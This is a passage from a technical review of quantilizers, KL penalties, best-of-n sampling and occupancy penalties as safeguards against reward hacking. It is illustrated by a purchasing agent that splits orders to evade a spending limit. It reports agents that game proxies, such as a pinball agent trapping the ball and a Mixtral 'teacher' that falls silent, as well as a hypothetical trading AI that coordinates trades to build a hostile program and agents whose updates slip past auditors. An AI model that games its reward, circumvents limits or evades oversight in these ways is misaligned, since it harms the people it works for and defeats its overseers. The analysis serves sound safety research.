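The result also depends on whether the agent chooses between actions, states or policies. In one of their examples, one action leads to a good state worth slightly less than 1, and many other actions lead to a corrupt state that appears to be worth 1 but is truly worth 0. An agent that picks actions by the Boltzmann rule nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, because so many actions lead there. The quantilizer chooses between the two states and picks the good one half the time. Choosing at random among policies could fail in the same way as the Boltzmann rule, since many policies may get their reward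 from the same corrupt state. For environments where an agent can't stay in one place, the researchers therefore define a version of the quantilizer whose policies must get their rewards from different states. They acknowledge that it would need far too much data and computation to be practical.

They tested the simple version on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9 each. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. Q-learning is a standard method that mostly takes the action with the highest estimated value, and softmax Q-learning chooses actions using the Boltzmann rule.

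| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | Quantilizer, threshold 0.5 | Quantilizer, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

With four goal tiles, a fair draw finds a goal 4 times in 5 and earns 0.72 on average. This is close to the results, which varied a lot from run to run because an agent that drew the corrupt tile stayed on it. The formula gives a threshold of 0.8 for this grid, but with a single goal tile that threshold did worst of the three. This is unsurprising, since the formula relies on high rewards being common and only 1 tile in 25 offered one.

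### When the proxy also omits benefits

Taylor's guarantee assumes that the proxy leaves out only harm. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined what happens without this assumption. He divides true performance into an explicit reward, which the agent knows, and an implicit reward, which it doesn't. The agent can infer only that the implicit reward averages at least −k over the human demonstrations. The idea is that a good teacher may forget to mention something, but must then demonstrate it properly.

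If the implicit reward can never exceed some limit c, a quantilizer is guaranteed an average performance of at least

average explicit reward − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

No other rule with the same cap has a better guarantee. When c is zero, this is Taylor's result. But even a small c can ruin the guarantee. If some plans could have a hidden benefit of up to 0.1, such as goodwill from a local supplier, the guarantee with q = 0.01 drops from 0.79 to −9.11. In the worst case, every plan in the top 1% does a harm of 10 and every other plan brings a benefit of 0.1. The buyers' average is still −0.001, so their record looks fine, but the quantilizer picks only harmful plans.

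The limit on order splitting still holds, because it depends on how often buyers split orders and not on their average hidden cost. Designers who know which behaviour they want to keep rare can therefore still rely on the cap, but its protection against harms they have not identified becomes weak.

Carey also considers implicit rewards that have a lower limit but no upper one. The best guarantee then comes from maximizing or imitating, never from anything in between. If harm can't exceed 10, a maximizing purchasing agent is guaranteed at least 0.903 − 10 = −9.097, while an imitator is guaranteed 0.599. If harm can't exceed 0.2, maximizing guarantees 0.703 and is the better choice.

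If harm and benefit are both unlimited, only exact imitation of humans offers any guarantee. Any other rule chooses some option more often than humans do and another less often. A huge benefit from the second option could offset a huge harm from the first in the human average, so the harm would not show up there.

| What the implicit reward can be | Rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Any harm, but limited or no benefit | Quantilizing |
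| Limited harm, any benefit | Maximizing or imitating |
| Any harm and any benefit | Imitating exactly |

For the spending limit, the first row seems about right, since it is hard to think of a large benefit of splitting that the proxy would miss. Carey concludes that quantilization offers useful guarantees only in the case that row describes.

Another of his theorems shows that if a rule gives any probability to an option that humans never choose, its possible loss is unlimited, because the demonstrations contain no information about that option. If the purchasing agent can place an order at any instant, the probability that a human would choose any particular instant is zero. When options vary continuously like this, an agent that always picks a single best plan has no guaranteed limit on its loss, even if it maximizes a weighted sum of its score and its resemblance to human behaviour.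 A quantilizer avoids this problem by spreading its choices over a range of plans.

### Tests with human demonstrations

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, each with a proxy that a learning agent could exploit.

| Environment | Proxy reward | True reward | Demonstrations | What the maximizing agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car-RR, a car between two hills | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
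| Hopper-RR, a simulated hopping robot | Average forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | About 3,800 | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball-RR, an Atari game | Score in the game | Score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 | Trapped the ball indefinitely |

The experimenter played Mountain Car by hand. Carey and a student volunteer produced the Hopper demonstrations in about four hours, and the pinball games came from an existing collection of human play. To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by the proxy and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction q, using values of q from 0.5 down to 0.01. He compared these networks with one that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

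In all three environments, the maximizing agent earned a high proxy reward but a low true reward, and the quantilizers earned a higher true reward than it did. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than the imitator, while those with a larger q did about the same as the imitator. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. According to the paper's abstract, quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but imitation was one of the baselines and did better in two of the three tasks.

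Quantilizers did best in Hopper, even though they had a theoretical guarantee only in Video Pinball, the only environment where the implicit reward had an upper limit. The guarantee applies to an ideal quantilizer, but Carey points out that his had only a sample of human behaviour to learn from and could only approximate the top fraction of it. The samples were probably too small for a low q. The top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games, compared with 38 demonstrations in Hopper. In pinball, lowering q didn't even reliably raise the proxy score, which suggests that the networks hadn't learned to imitate the best games.

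These experiments are old and used small networks. They show that imitating good demonstrations is safer than maximizing a bad proxy, which few people would doubt. They provide much weaker evidence that selecting the top fraction is better than imitating everyone. They also didn't measure how often an agent chose a rare forbidden option at each value of q, which is what the cap limits.

More recent experiments have tested related methods. In *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot's control model proposed 75 candidates, and a separate verifier scored them. Always taking the highest score favoured candidates that the verifier had overrated. The researchers instead drew a candidate at random, favouring those with higher scores, and tried several degrees of randomness on 60 cases with ten repetitions each. No single setting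 was best at both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error, and the researchers described the improvement as modest. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) starts from an assumption close to Taylor's, that a language model's reward score is accurate only for its typical answers. Its method subtracts a penalty from the scores of unusual answers, then takes the highest score instead of choosing at random as a quantilizer does.

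## Imitation-anchored policies: which kinds of closeness protect

Developers of language models rarely use quantilizers, but they commonly use a looser version of the idea. They train a model to earn a higher reward while keeping it close, on average, to an earlier model that imitates people. For the spending limit, such an imitation-anchored policy can be more than fifty times worse than a quantilizer that has moved equally far from human behaviour.

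*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) explains the training to economists. A model first learns to predict text that people have written, which makes it a rough imitator of them. People then compare pairs of its answers, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Finally, they train the first model to give answers that score high on predicted reward minus a penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour. They include the penalty because the reward model learned from ordinary answers and may badly misjudge strange ones. For the purchasing agent, the earlier model would imitate the human buyers, and the reward would be the proxy utility.

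### An average is weaker than a cap

The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the earlier model chooses option x with probability Q(x) and the trained agent chooses it with probability P(x), then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x))

For each option, the formula takes the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. It then averages these logarithms, weighting each by how often the trained agent chooses that option. The result is zero if nothing has changed and infinite if the agent does something the earlier model never does. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

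A quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes each option it keeps 100 times as likely as under the base distribution. Its KL divergence from that distribution is the average logarithm of this ratio, which is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Any other agent that makes no option more than 100 times as likely can't exceed this divergence.

The reverse isn't true. Suppose the designers drop the cap and require only a KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats. The cheapest way for an agent to split with probability s is to keep all its other choices in their old proportions. With the human rate of 0.0001, this gives a divergence of

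s × ln(s/0.0001) + (1 − s) × ln((1 − s)/0.9999)

At s = 0.574, the first term is 4.97 and the second is −0.36, for a total of 4.6. The agent can therefore split 57% of its orders, while the quantilizer splits at most 1%. Splitting has become 5,740 times as likely, but the logarithm of that ratio is only 8.7.

Two other measures are also common. The chi-squared divergence (χ²) averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm, then subtracts 1. Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability for any group of options. The table sets each limit at the quantilizer's value and shows how much splitting would be possible under that limit alone.

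| What the designers limit | Quantilizer's value (q = 0.01) | Most splitting the limit allows | Average hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio (probability cap) | 100 | 1% | 0.1 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 99 | 10% | 1.0 |
| KL divergence | 4.6 nats | 57% | 5.7 |
| Total variation distance | 0.99 | 99% | 9.9 |

The chi-squared figure comes from s²/0.0001, which is about 100 when s is 0.1. A measure that is less affected by one very large ratio gives less protection to a restriction that people almost never break.

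*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that under a limit on total variation distance, only the actions that maximize the score become more likely, even if the designers have a perfect model of a trustworthy human. Such a limit also allows actions that the human would never take. A finite KL limit at least keeps the probability of those actions at zero.

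### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling caps how much more likely any option can become, without further training. The agent draws n plans from the earlier model and takes the one with the highest score. No option can become more than n times as likely as before, so n plays the same role as 1/q. With n = 100, the purchasing agent splits about 1% of its orders, like the maximizer described earlier that picks from a fresh list of 100 human plans.

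If no plans tie, the KL divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 nats for n = 100. So an agent at 3.6 nats and a quantilizer at 4.6 nats both split about 1% of orders, while another agent at 4.6 nats splits 57%. A designer can therefore infer little from the KL divergence alone about whether an agent will obey the spending limit.

The cap loosens as n grows, and with 10,000 draws the agent splits 63% of the time. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n suffers from reward hacking when n is large, and present an alternative whose results don't get worse with more draws. The turning-point result in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* suggests a simpler remedy. Designers who can measure the true reward could stop raising n when that reward starts to fall.

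### With a penalty, the size of the gain matters

Most training uses a penalty instead of a strict limit. The agent maximizes its average reward minus β (beta) times its KL divergence, where β is the weight of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

P*(x) = Q(x) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z

Here r(x) is the reward for option x, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any policy P, the agent's objective equals β ln Z − β × KL(P‖P*). The first term doesn't depend on P. The second is at most zero and equals zero only when P equals P*, so P* maximizes the objective.

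*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a belief update that starts from the earlier model and treats the reward as evidence. The Boltzmann rule with a temperature of β is the special case in which the earlier model gives every option the same probability.

If a workaround scores δ more than the compliant plan, the formula multiplies its odds by e^(δ/β). For example, suppose the earlier model splits one order in 10,000 and waits for the manager on all the others.

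| Method | Splits if the gain is 0.003 | Splits if the gain is 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 1% | 1% |
| Best of 100 | 1% | 1% |
| KL limit of 4.6 nats | 57% | 57% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.013% | 0.2% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.001 | 0.2% | Nearly 100% |

The penalty is the only method here under which a smaller gain makes circumvention rarer. With β = 0.01 and a gain of 0.003, the agent splits orders only slightly more often than people do. It splits half its orders when the gain reaches about 9.2β, because 9.2 is the logarithm of the human odds against splitting. The penalty therefore protects the restriction if the largest plausible gain is well below β × ln(1/human rate).

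A strict KL limit gives no such protection when gains are small. If splitting is the only way to raise the score, the agent uses the whole allowance even for a gain of one millionth. *Catastrophic Goodhart* notes that developers often adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. This in effect turns the penalty back into a limit.

A penalty can also imply a probability cap if the reward has a maximum. No option can become more than e^(gap/β) times as likely as it was under the earlier model, where the gap is the maximum reward minus the earlier model's average reward. If human plans average 0.60 and the best possible score is 0.903, a β of 0.066 guarantees a cap of about 100. With β at 0.01, the guaranteed cap is over ten trillion, which is too high to be useful.

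### A rare bad answer with a slightly higher reward

Gans gives an example in which a reward lead of 0.02 is enough to ruin a model. The model can give one of three answers to a question. An answer's true quality is the probability that it is acceptable, but the reward gives quality a weight of only 0.6 and a misleading feature the other 0.4.

| | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
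| Probability before training | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| True quality | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Misleading feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Reward | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

Before training, the bad answer is rare, so the reward has a correlation of 0.88 with true quality and looks trustworthy. But Gans proves that as β approaches zero, the probability of the bad answer approaches one.

| Penalty weight β | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Bad answer | Average quality |
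|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 77% | Nearly 0% | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.001 | Nearly 0% | Nearly 0% | Nearly 100% | 0.40 |

At first, training mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones, because that raises the reward by 0.14. Once the mediocre answers are gone, the only way left to raise the reward is to replace good answers with bad ones, which adds 0.02. When β is 0.1, this small difference has little effect, but when β is 0.001, it multiplies the odds of the bad answer by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million.

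The final model has moved 3.9 nats from the original because the original gave the bad answer 2% of the time, and ln(1/0.02) is about 3.9. A limit of 4.6 nats would therefore not have restrained it. Best-of-n also does badly, since ten draws from the original model have an 18% chance of including the bad answer and 100 draws have an 87% chance.

Gans suggests a larger β where the reward may be wrong. He also considers leaving the model unchanged and choosing among its answers, which makes the criteria easier to change later. That helps if the designers discover that the reward was flawed, but until they do, the selection favours the same bad answer.

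### Rewards with extreme errors

The reward in Gans's example has a maximum. *Catastrophic Goodhart* studies what a KL penalty guarantees when the reward has no maximum, which depends on how quickly very high rewards become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. The paper proves that if the earlier model's rewards are heavy-tailed, policies exist with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

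The policy makes extreme rewards just likely enough to raise its average reward. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, and the policy raises it to 1/t. This adds at least about 1 to the average reward. The KL divergence is about 0.013 nats for t = 1,000 and less than 0.0001 nats for t = 1,000,000. If the chance of a reward above t is instead e⁻ᵗ, which is not heavy-tailed, raising it to 1/t produces a KL divergence of about 1 nat however large t becomes.

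If the extreme rewards come from errors in the reward model, the true value need not rise. The agent behaves normally nearly all the time but occasionally produces something that the reward model scores far too highly. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true value, then in theory the true value rises without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that value has no maximum.

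The researchers tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) and 16,000 shorter sequences that a chat model had written. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, although Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences that Starling would overrate. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would have diverged from the original policy by about 13 nats and raised the average reward by only 0.026.

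So this search found no way to get enormous rewards from these reward models while staying close to the original policy. But the researchers acknowledge that the reassuring theorem requires independent errors, which real reward models probably don't have. Leo Gao and colleagues had found in earlier experiments that optimizing a reward model too hard makes true performance fall. Dependence between the errors and the true value could explain why this happens even with light tails.

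That condition matters for the purchasing agent. Its score can't exceed 1, so it can't have a heavy tail of high rewards. But its errors are far from independent of the true value, since the proxy is wrong by 10 for exactly the plans that do harm. Capping the reward rules out the extreme policies in the theorem but doesn't protect the spending limit. It can also create new errors. In the paper's example, a trading agent would no longer distinguish between a large loss and a ruinous one.

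### Imitators that can't rule things out

All these calculations assume that the earlier model is an accurate imitator. Cohen and colleagues argue that even an ideal imitator would be a poor anchor in new situations, because its predictions of what people would do there would be uncertain.

The problem begins with KL divergence, which depends on the direction in which it is measured. Suppose human buyers never share passwords, but the imitator hedges its predictions and gives this a probability of 1 in 1,000. The imitator is still very close to the humans by the measure used in its training. But an agent that copies the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator and an infinite one from the humans.

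Their main theorem concerns an imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave. It gives more weight to hypotheses that fit the data and to those that a short program can express. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any hypothesis about the humans, and an event that has never happened before, such as the first order through a new purchasing system.
2. Construct a second hypothesis, under which people behave in the same way until that event and then maximize the agent's reward.
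3. Both hypotheses have made identical predictions so far, so no amount of past data can favour the first. The second loses weight only because its program is slightly longer.
4. The imitator therefore gives the switch some probability, and the agent can make the switch certain at a one-time cost that depends on the extra length.

If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the imitator gives the switch a probability of at least about one in a million, so making the switch adds at most 14 nats to the agent's divergence from the imitator. After that, maximizing the reward adds no more divergence, even if the real humans would never behave that way. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and the researchers prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

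No real model reasons like this imitator, so the researchers also ran an experiment with Mixtral, a language model close to the best available in 2024. The agent played a teacher in a 256-token conversation and earned a reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Unmodified Mixtral played the student and also served as the anchor. The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty for diverging from the anchor. A weak penalty no longer constrained the agent once it found a rewarding enough strategy, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning anything. They therefore capped the agent's total divergence at 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

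With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing. When the teacher stays silent, the student soon does too, and an empty reply is scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Mixtral assigned low probability to the first few silences, so they used most of the allowance, but once the pattern was established, further silences used almost none. With 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time. When another language model compared the conversations, it preferred the original Mixtral's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of cases and to the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

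An allowance of 10 nats permits behaviour that the anchor would show in about 1 conversation in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly respond with silence to a remark like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the imitator but moved more than 10 nats from the people being imitated. Making the conversations longer without raising the total allowance didn't make silence less frequent, even though the divergence per token fell. An agent's behaviour can therefore change completely even when its divergence per token is low.

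The evidence is partial. Silence was a simple strategy, but the experiment didn't show that reward-maximizing strategies are simple in general, as the theorem requires. The silence was also only bad teaching. The sample was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little.

Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the humans and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses put the rate of order splitting at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, it uses 1 in 10,000. The imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a human for help with the remainder. If one of the plausible hypotheses is true, an agent within some KL limit of this imitator is within the same limit of the humans. The requests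 for help become rare over time.

For actions that people never take, this works as well as a ban. But it still limits only the average divergence, so a rare action can become common. If real buyers split 1 order in 10,000, an agent within 4.6 nats of them can split 57% of the time, so the spending limit would also need a probability cap. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of the pessimistic imitator, and Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it.

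### Penalizing the situations an agent reaches

The silent teacher was penalized only once, for an unusual move, and then behaved in a way that its anchor policy rated as likely. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a penalty that continues after the first move. It compares how often the agent and a base policy reach each situation and take each action there, which they call the occupancy measure.

Suppose 1 buyer in 10,000 moves the company's account to a supplier portal that skips the manager's review, and then orders normally. An agent that does this at the start and then places 1,000 orders makes one very unusual choice, so a KL penalty on its actions totals 9.2 nats, or 0.009 nats per order. But the agent now spends all its time on a portal where buyers spend 1/10,000 of theirs, which gives a chi-squared divergence of 9,999.

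Their penalty is a weight times the square root of this chi-squared divergence. If the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of c over the base policy's behaviour, the weight is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − c²). A poorer proxy therefore gets a stronger penalty.

This penalty works well in the running example. The proxy's standard deviation over human orders is 0.3 and the correlation is 0.95, so the weight is about 0.095. If the agent only waits or splits, each extra percentage point of splitting adds about 1 to the square root of the divergence. This raises the penalty by 0.095 and the score by only 0.00003. Splitting wouldn't be worthwhile until the gain per split reached about 9.5, which is close to the hidden harm of 10. The penalty is about the right size because the human data contained a few splits, and their harm lowered the correlation.

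The method can fail when the correlation is estimated from too small a sample. If the designers audited 1,000 orders, they would have about a 90% chance of seeing no splits. If they saw none, the proxy would look perfect, the weight would be set to zero, and the agent would split every order.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and on a language model. In the traffic simulation, the proxy rewarded a higher average speed, while the true reward favored a shorter total commuting time. The two are correlated when people drive normally, but that correlation no longer held when an agent optimized for speed. Penalizing occupancy gave a higher true reward than penalizing actions in all four settings. In some settings, they struggled to find any penalty on actions that both prevented reward hacking and allowed a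 useful improvement. Chi-squared penalties were also less sensitive to the choice of weight than KL penalties and often gave better results.

Liu and colleagues, who train against the worst true reward that fits the correlation, get a similar formula with a stronger penalty. They divide the penalty's weight by the correlation c, which increases it by only about 5% for a good proxy with a correlation of 0.95, but makes it ten times as large at 0.1. They also subtract a term from the divergence, which reduces the penalty for changes that the proxy itself accounts for. Another version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and shows designers which weights would hurt the agent most. For purchasing, this could reveal that the policy is vulnerable if missed reviews matter, but only if someone had listed them as a feature.

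### Some pressure, but not too much

In Gans's example, average quality rose from 0.74 to 0.82 and then fell to 0.40 as the penalty weakened. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that an intermediate level of optimization can beat both keeping the base distribution and maximizing fully. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law and measures optimization pressure by 1/β, which is zero at the first extreme and unlimited at the second.

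The first half of the result compares a little pressure with none. The base distribution here consists of the best policies anyone could choose without knowing anything about the environment or the true reward. The theorem assumes a finite number of policies and outcomes, and some chance that these base policies differ in true value. Under these assumptions, some proxy and some positive level of pressure do better than the base distribution, however little information the designers can convey about what they want.

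The proof uses a proxy that equals a small multiple of the true reward plus independent random noise. As pressure rises from zero, policies with above-average proxy scores become more likely. The true value initially rises at a rate equal to the covariance between the proxy and the true value, a measure of how much the two vary together. Independent noise cancels out of this covariance on average, so the covariance is positive whenever the base policies differ in true value.

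The same calculation works when the base is human behaviour. In Gans's example, the covariance is positive and a little pressure helps. If human buyers only waited or split, the covariance would be negative, because the higher-scoring option does the harm. The best level of pressure would then be zero.

The second half comes from a separate theorem with stronger assumptions. The true rewards of different outcomes must be independent draws from the same distribution, and must have no connection to which outcomes the agent can bring about. A maximizer then reaches a given safety threshold only if its proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the true reward. The minimum is

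(1/a) × D

where a is the average probability of achieving even the most attainable outcome when a capable agent aims for it. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips, one that succeeds with a probability equal to the safety threshold and one that succeeds about as often as an agent maximizing an arbitrary reward does well. If the threshold is 0.5, the second probability is 0.01 and a is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. With less information than this, full optimization falls below the threshold, while the first theorem still offers a proxy and a level of pressure that beat the base.

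The independence assumption is doubtful, since learning that one split order is harmful reveals a lot about other split orders. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into known groups, with equal rewards within each group, and argue that the amount of information required would often still be huge. But the groups must still be independent, so we can conclude little from the theorem about designers whose proxy generalizes well.

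Goldilocks' Law also gives no way to find the right level of pressure, since its proof shows only that the true value rises at first. Even at the right level, a restriction can fail more often while the average improves. In Gans's example, average quality peaks at 0.86 when β is about 0.035, but at that point the model gives the bad answer in almost 7% of cases, more than three times as often as before training.

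## Whether the protection survives repetition, self-modification and delegation

A company would use its purchasing agent for years, so the limit has to hold over many decisions, not just one. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can split up to 1% of its large orders. If it decides on each order independently, then over 100 orders its chance of splitting at least one can reach 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. For human buyers, who split 1 order in 10,000, that chance is 1%.

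How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. If every split costs the company 10, the quantilizer causes an average harm of 10 over 100 orders and the human buyers cause 0.1, so the ratio is still 100. But suppose the company loses its operating licence at the first split. To guarantee a risk of at most 1% over 100 orders, the designers would have to cap the agent at about 1 split in 10,000 orders. That is the human rate, so q would have to be almost 1, and the agent would merely imitate the buyers.

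### How small gains add up

Gains also add up, so whether the agent can wait for the manager depends on how many orders it treats as one choice. Splitting one order gains 0.003, which is within a tolerance of 0.01, so an agent that considers one order at a time can wait. A policy of splitting ten orders gains 0.03, which is outside the tolerance. If the agent has to come within 0.01 of the best total for all ten, it can wait on at most three, because 3 × 0.003 = 0.009, and it must split the other seven. With 100 orders and the same tolerance, it can still wait on only three.

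The psychologist R. Duncan Luce studied a human version of this problem. Standard utility theory assumes that indifference is transitive, so someone who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, must be indifferent between A and C. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) drops this assumption because people can't perceive very small differences in utility.

*Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) quotes his counterexample, which uses 401 cups of coffee. The first cup contains one cube of sugar, and each later cup contains one hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last contains five cubes. A person who prefers one cube to five can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so they are indifferent at each of the 400 steps but still prefer the first cup to the last.

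Luce described such preferences with a structure called a semiorder, which has three conditions:

1. The agent never prefers an option to itself.
2. If it prefers w to x and y to z, then it also prefers w to z or y to x.
3. If it prefers w to x and x to y, then for any option z, it prefers w to z or z to y.

The logicians Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes later proved that, for a finite set of options, these conditions hold exactly when there is a utility function u and a fixed positive threshold ε such that

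the agent prefers x to y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + ε

A threshold leads to the second condition. If u(w) exceeds u(x) by more than ε and u(y) exceeds u(z) by more than ε, then the differences u(w) − u(z) and u(y) − u(x) add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them must exceed ε. In Luce's own version, the threshold can vary with the level of utility.

The purchasing agent's policies for ten orders resemble the row of cups. With a threshold of 0.01, the agent is indifferent between splitting any number of orders and splitting one more. But it prefers splitting four orders to splitting none, because that gains 0.012. Whether it respects the spending limit may therefore depend on which policies it compares.

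A threshold also allows slow drift. Suppose the agent revises its ordering procedure every week and accepts any new version that scores within 0.01 of the current one. Twenty changes that each lose 0.009 would lower its score from 0.900 to 0.720, although it never accepted a change it considered worse. If it compared each new version with the original instead, it would reject the second change.

People who oversee an agent can drift in the same way. Suppose the company notices a software update only if it raises the average harm per order by more than 0.01. If each update makes the agent split another 0.05% of orders, the average harm rises by 0.005 each time and nobody notices. After 100 updates, the agent splits 5% of its orders and causes an average harm of 0.5 per order. Auditors who compared each version with the human buyers' record would catch the change at the third update.

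### Quantilizing one step or the whole sequence

A quantilizer can quantilize each decision separately, or it can rank whole sequences of decisions and pick from the top fraction. Taylor showed with a small example that these two methods can give different results.

Suppose an agent plays two games. In each, it names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility, and under the base distribution every number is equally likely. Let q be one eighth. If the agent quantilizes each game separately, it picks both numbers from between 0.875 and 1. If it quantilizes the two games together, it picks from the pairs that add up to at least 1.5, which are one eighth of all pairs.

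Now suppose all the hidden harm lies in pairs where both numbers are at least 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair 1 time in 64. The agent that quantilizes each game separately produces one every time, so it does 64 times the base harm. The agent that quantilizes the pair produces one 1 time in 8, so it does 8 times the base harm, which is the most the cap of 1/q allows. This agent is safer but earns less, averaging about 1.667 from the two games, compared with 1.875 for the agent that quantilizes separately and 1 under the base distribution.

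When an agent quantilizes each decision separately, the caps multiply. For q = 0.01, a particular pair of actions can become 10,000 times as likely as under the base distribution, and a particular series of three a million times as likely. In the running example, this undermines the protection if the designers quantilize the wrong unit. A split consists of two $4,000 orders, each ordinary by itself. An agent that quantilizes complete plans for meeting a requirement splits at most 1% of the time, but one that quantilizes each order form separately can split every time, because the cap is then 10,000 times the human buyers' rate of 1 in 10,000.

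If the harm is additive, meaning that the total is the sum of the harms of the separate decisions, quantilizing them separately is fine because the total stays within 1/q times the human total. But Taylor warned that assuming additive harm can be dangerous. She imagined a stock-trading AI that buys or sells one share of Google every minute, with a base distribution that makes each equally likely. Another computer records a 0 for every purchase and a 1 for every sale. After a million minutes, or nearly two years, the second computer runs the record as a program.

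If the AI sold only in the minutes that matched the 1s in the code of a hostile AI, it would bring that AI into existence. Yet the base distribution would give each of its choices at least a 50% chance. A designer who assumed that the harm of single trades adds up would conclude that the AI's trading was at most twice as harmful as random trading. An agent that quantilized each trade independently would not produce this pattern, because the pattern requires coordinating choices across all million trades. Taylor's point was that a test based on adding up the harm of single trades would approve an agent that did coordinate them. She left open whether some intermediate condition could permit independent quantilizing and still rule out the hostile program.

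Quantilizing the whole sequence limits such patterns, including repeated splits. The table gives the highest probabilities each method allows over 100 large orders, if human buyers decide independently.

| | Human buyers | Quantilizing each order, q = 0.01 | Quantilizing all 100 together, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one split | 1% | 63% | 99.5% |
| At least two splits | 0.005% | 26% | 0.5% |
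| Average total harm | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |

The agent would reach 99.5% only if nearly every sequence containing a split were among the top 1%. This is unlikely, because one split barely changes the total for 100 orders. Suppose the scores of human plans average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The total for 100 orders then has a standard deviation of 2, and a split adds about 0.3.

The same arithmetic explains why few designers would want this method. Good and bad plans mostly cancel out over 100 human decisions, so even the top 1% of sequences average only about 0.65 per order, while quantilizing each order separately achieves 0.89. Arbital raises a similar worry that a quantilizer would aim for worse long-run outcomes if good ones are very unlikely given the status quo.

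### Limiting how often an agent reaches each situation

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, developed a version of quantilizing between these extremes. It applies to a finite Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves among a fixed list of situations, each with a reward. Each action leads to the next situation with known probabilities.

Kosoy adds an unknown penalty for each situation. The designers know only that the penalties average at most 1 when the agent follows a reference policy, such as human behaviour. They choose a weight w for the penalties based on how much the proxy overestimates the true reward under that reference policy. The agent seeks the best guaranteed result, as if an adversary chose the penalties after seeing the agent's policy.

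The adversary's best move is to put the entire penalty on the situation whose frequency has grown by the largest factor. If the reference policy spends a share f of its time there, the penalty can be as large as 1/f. An agent that spends a share g of its time there suffers an average penalty of g/f. It therefore maximizes

average reward − w × (largest ratio of g to f in any situation)

For purchasing, w would be 0.001, the average hidden cost of a human decision. In the one-step case, an agent following this rule would pick q = 0.1 from the values compared earlier, so the designers wouldn't have to choose q.

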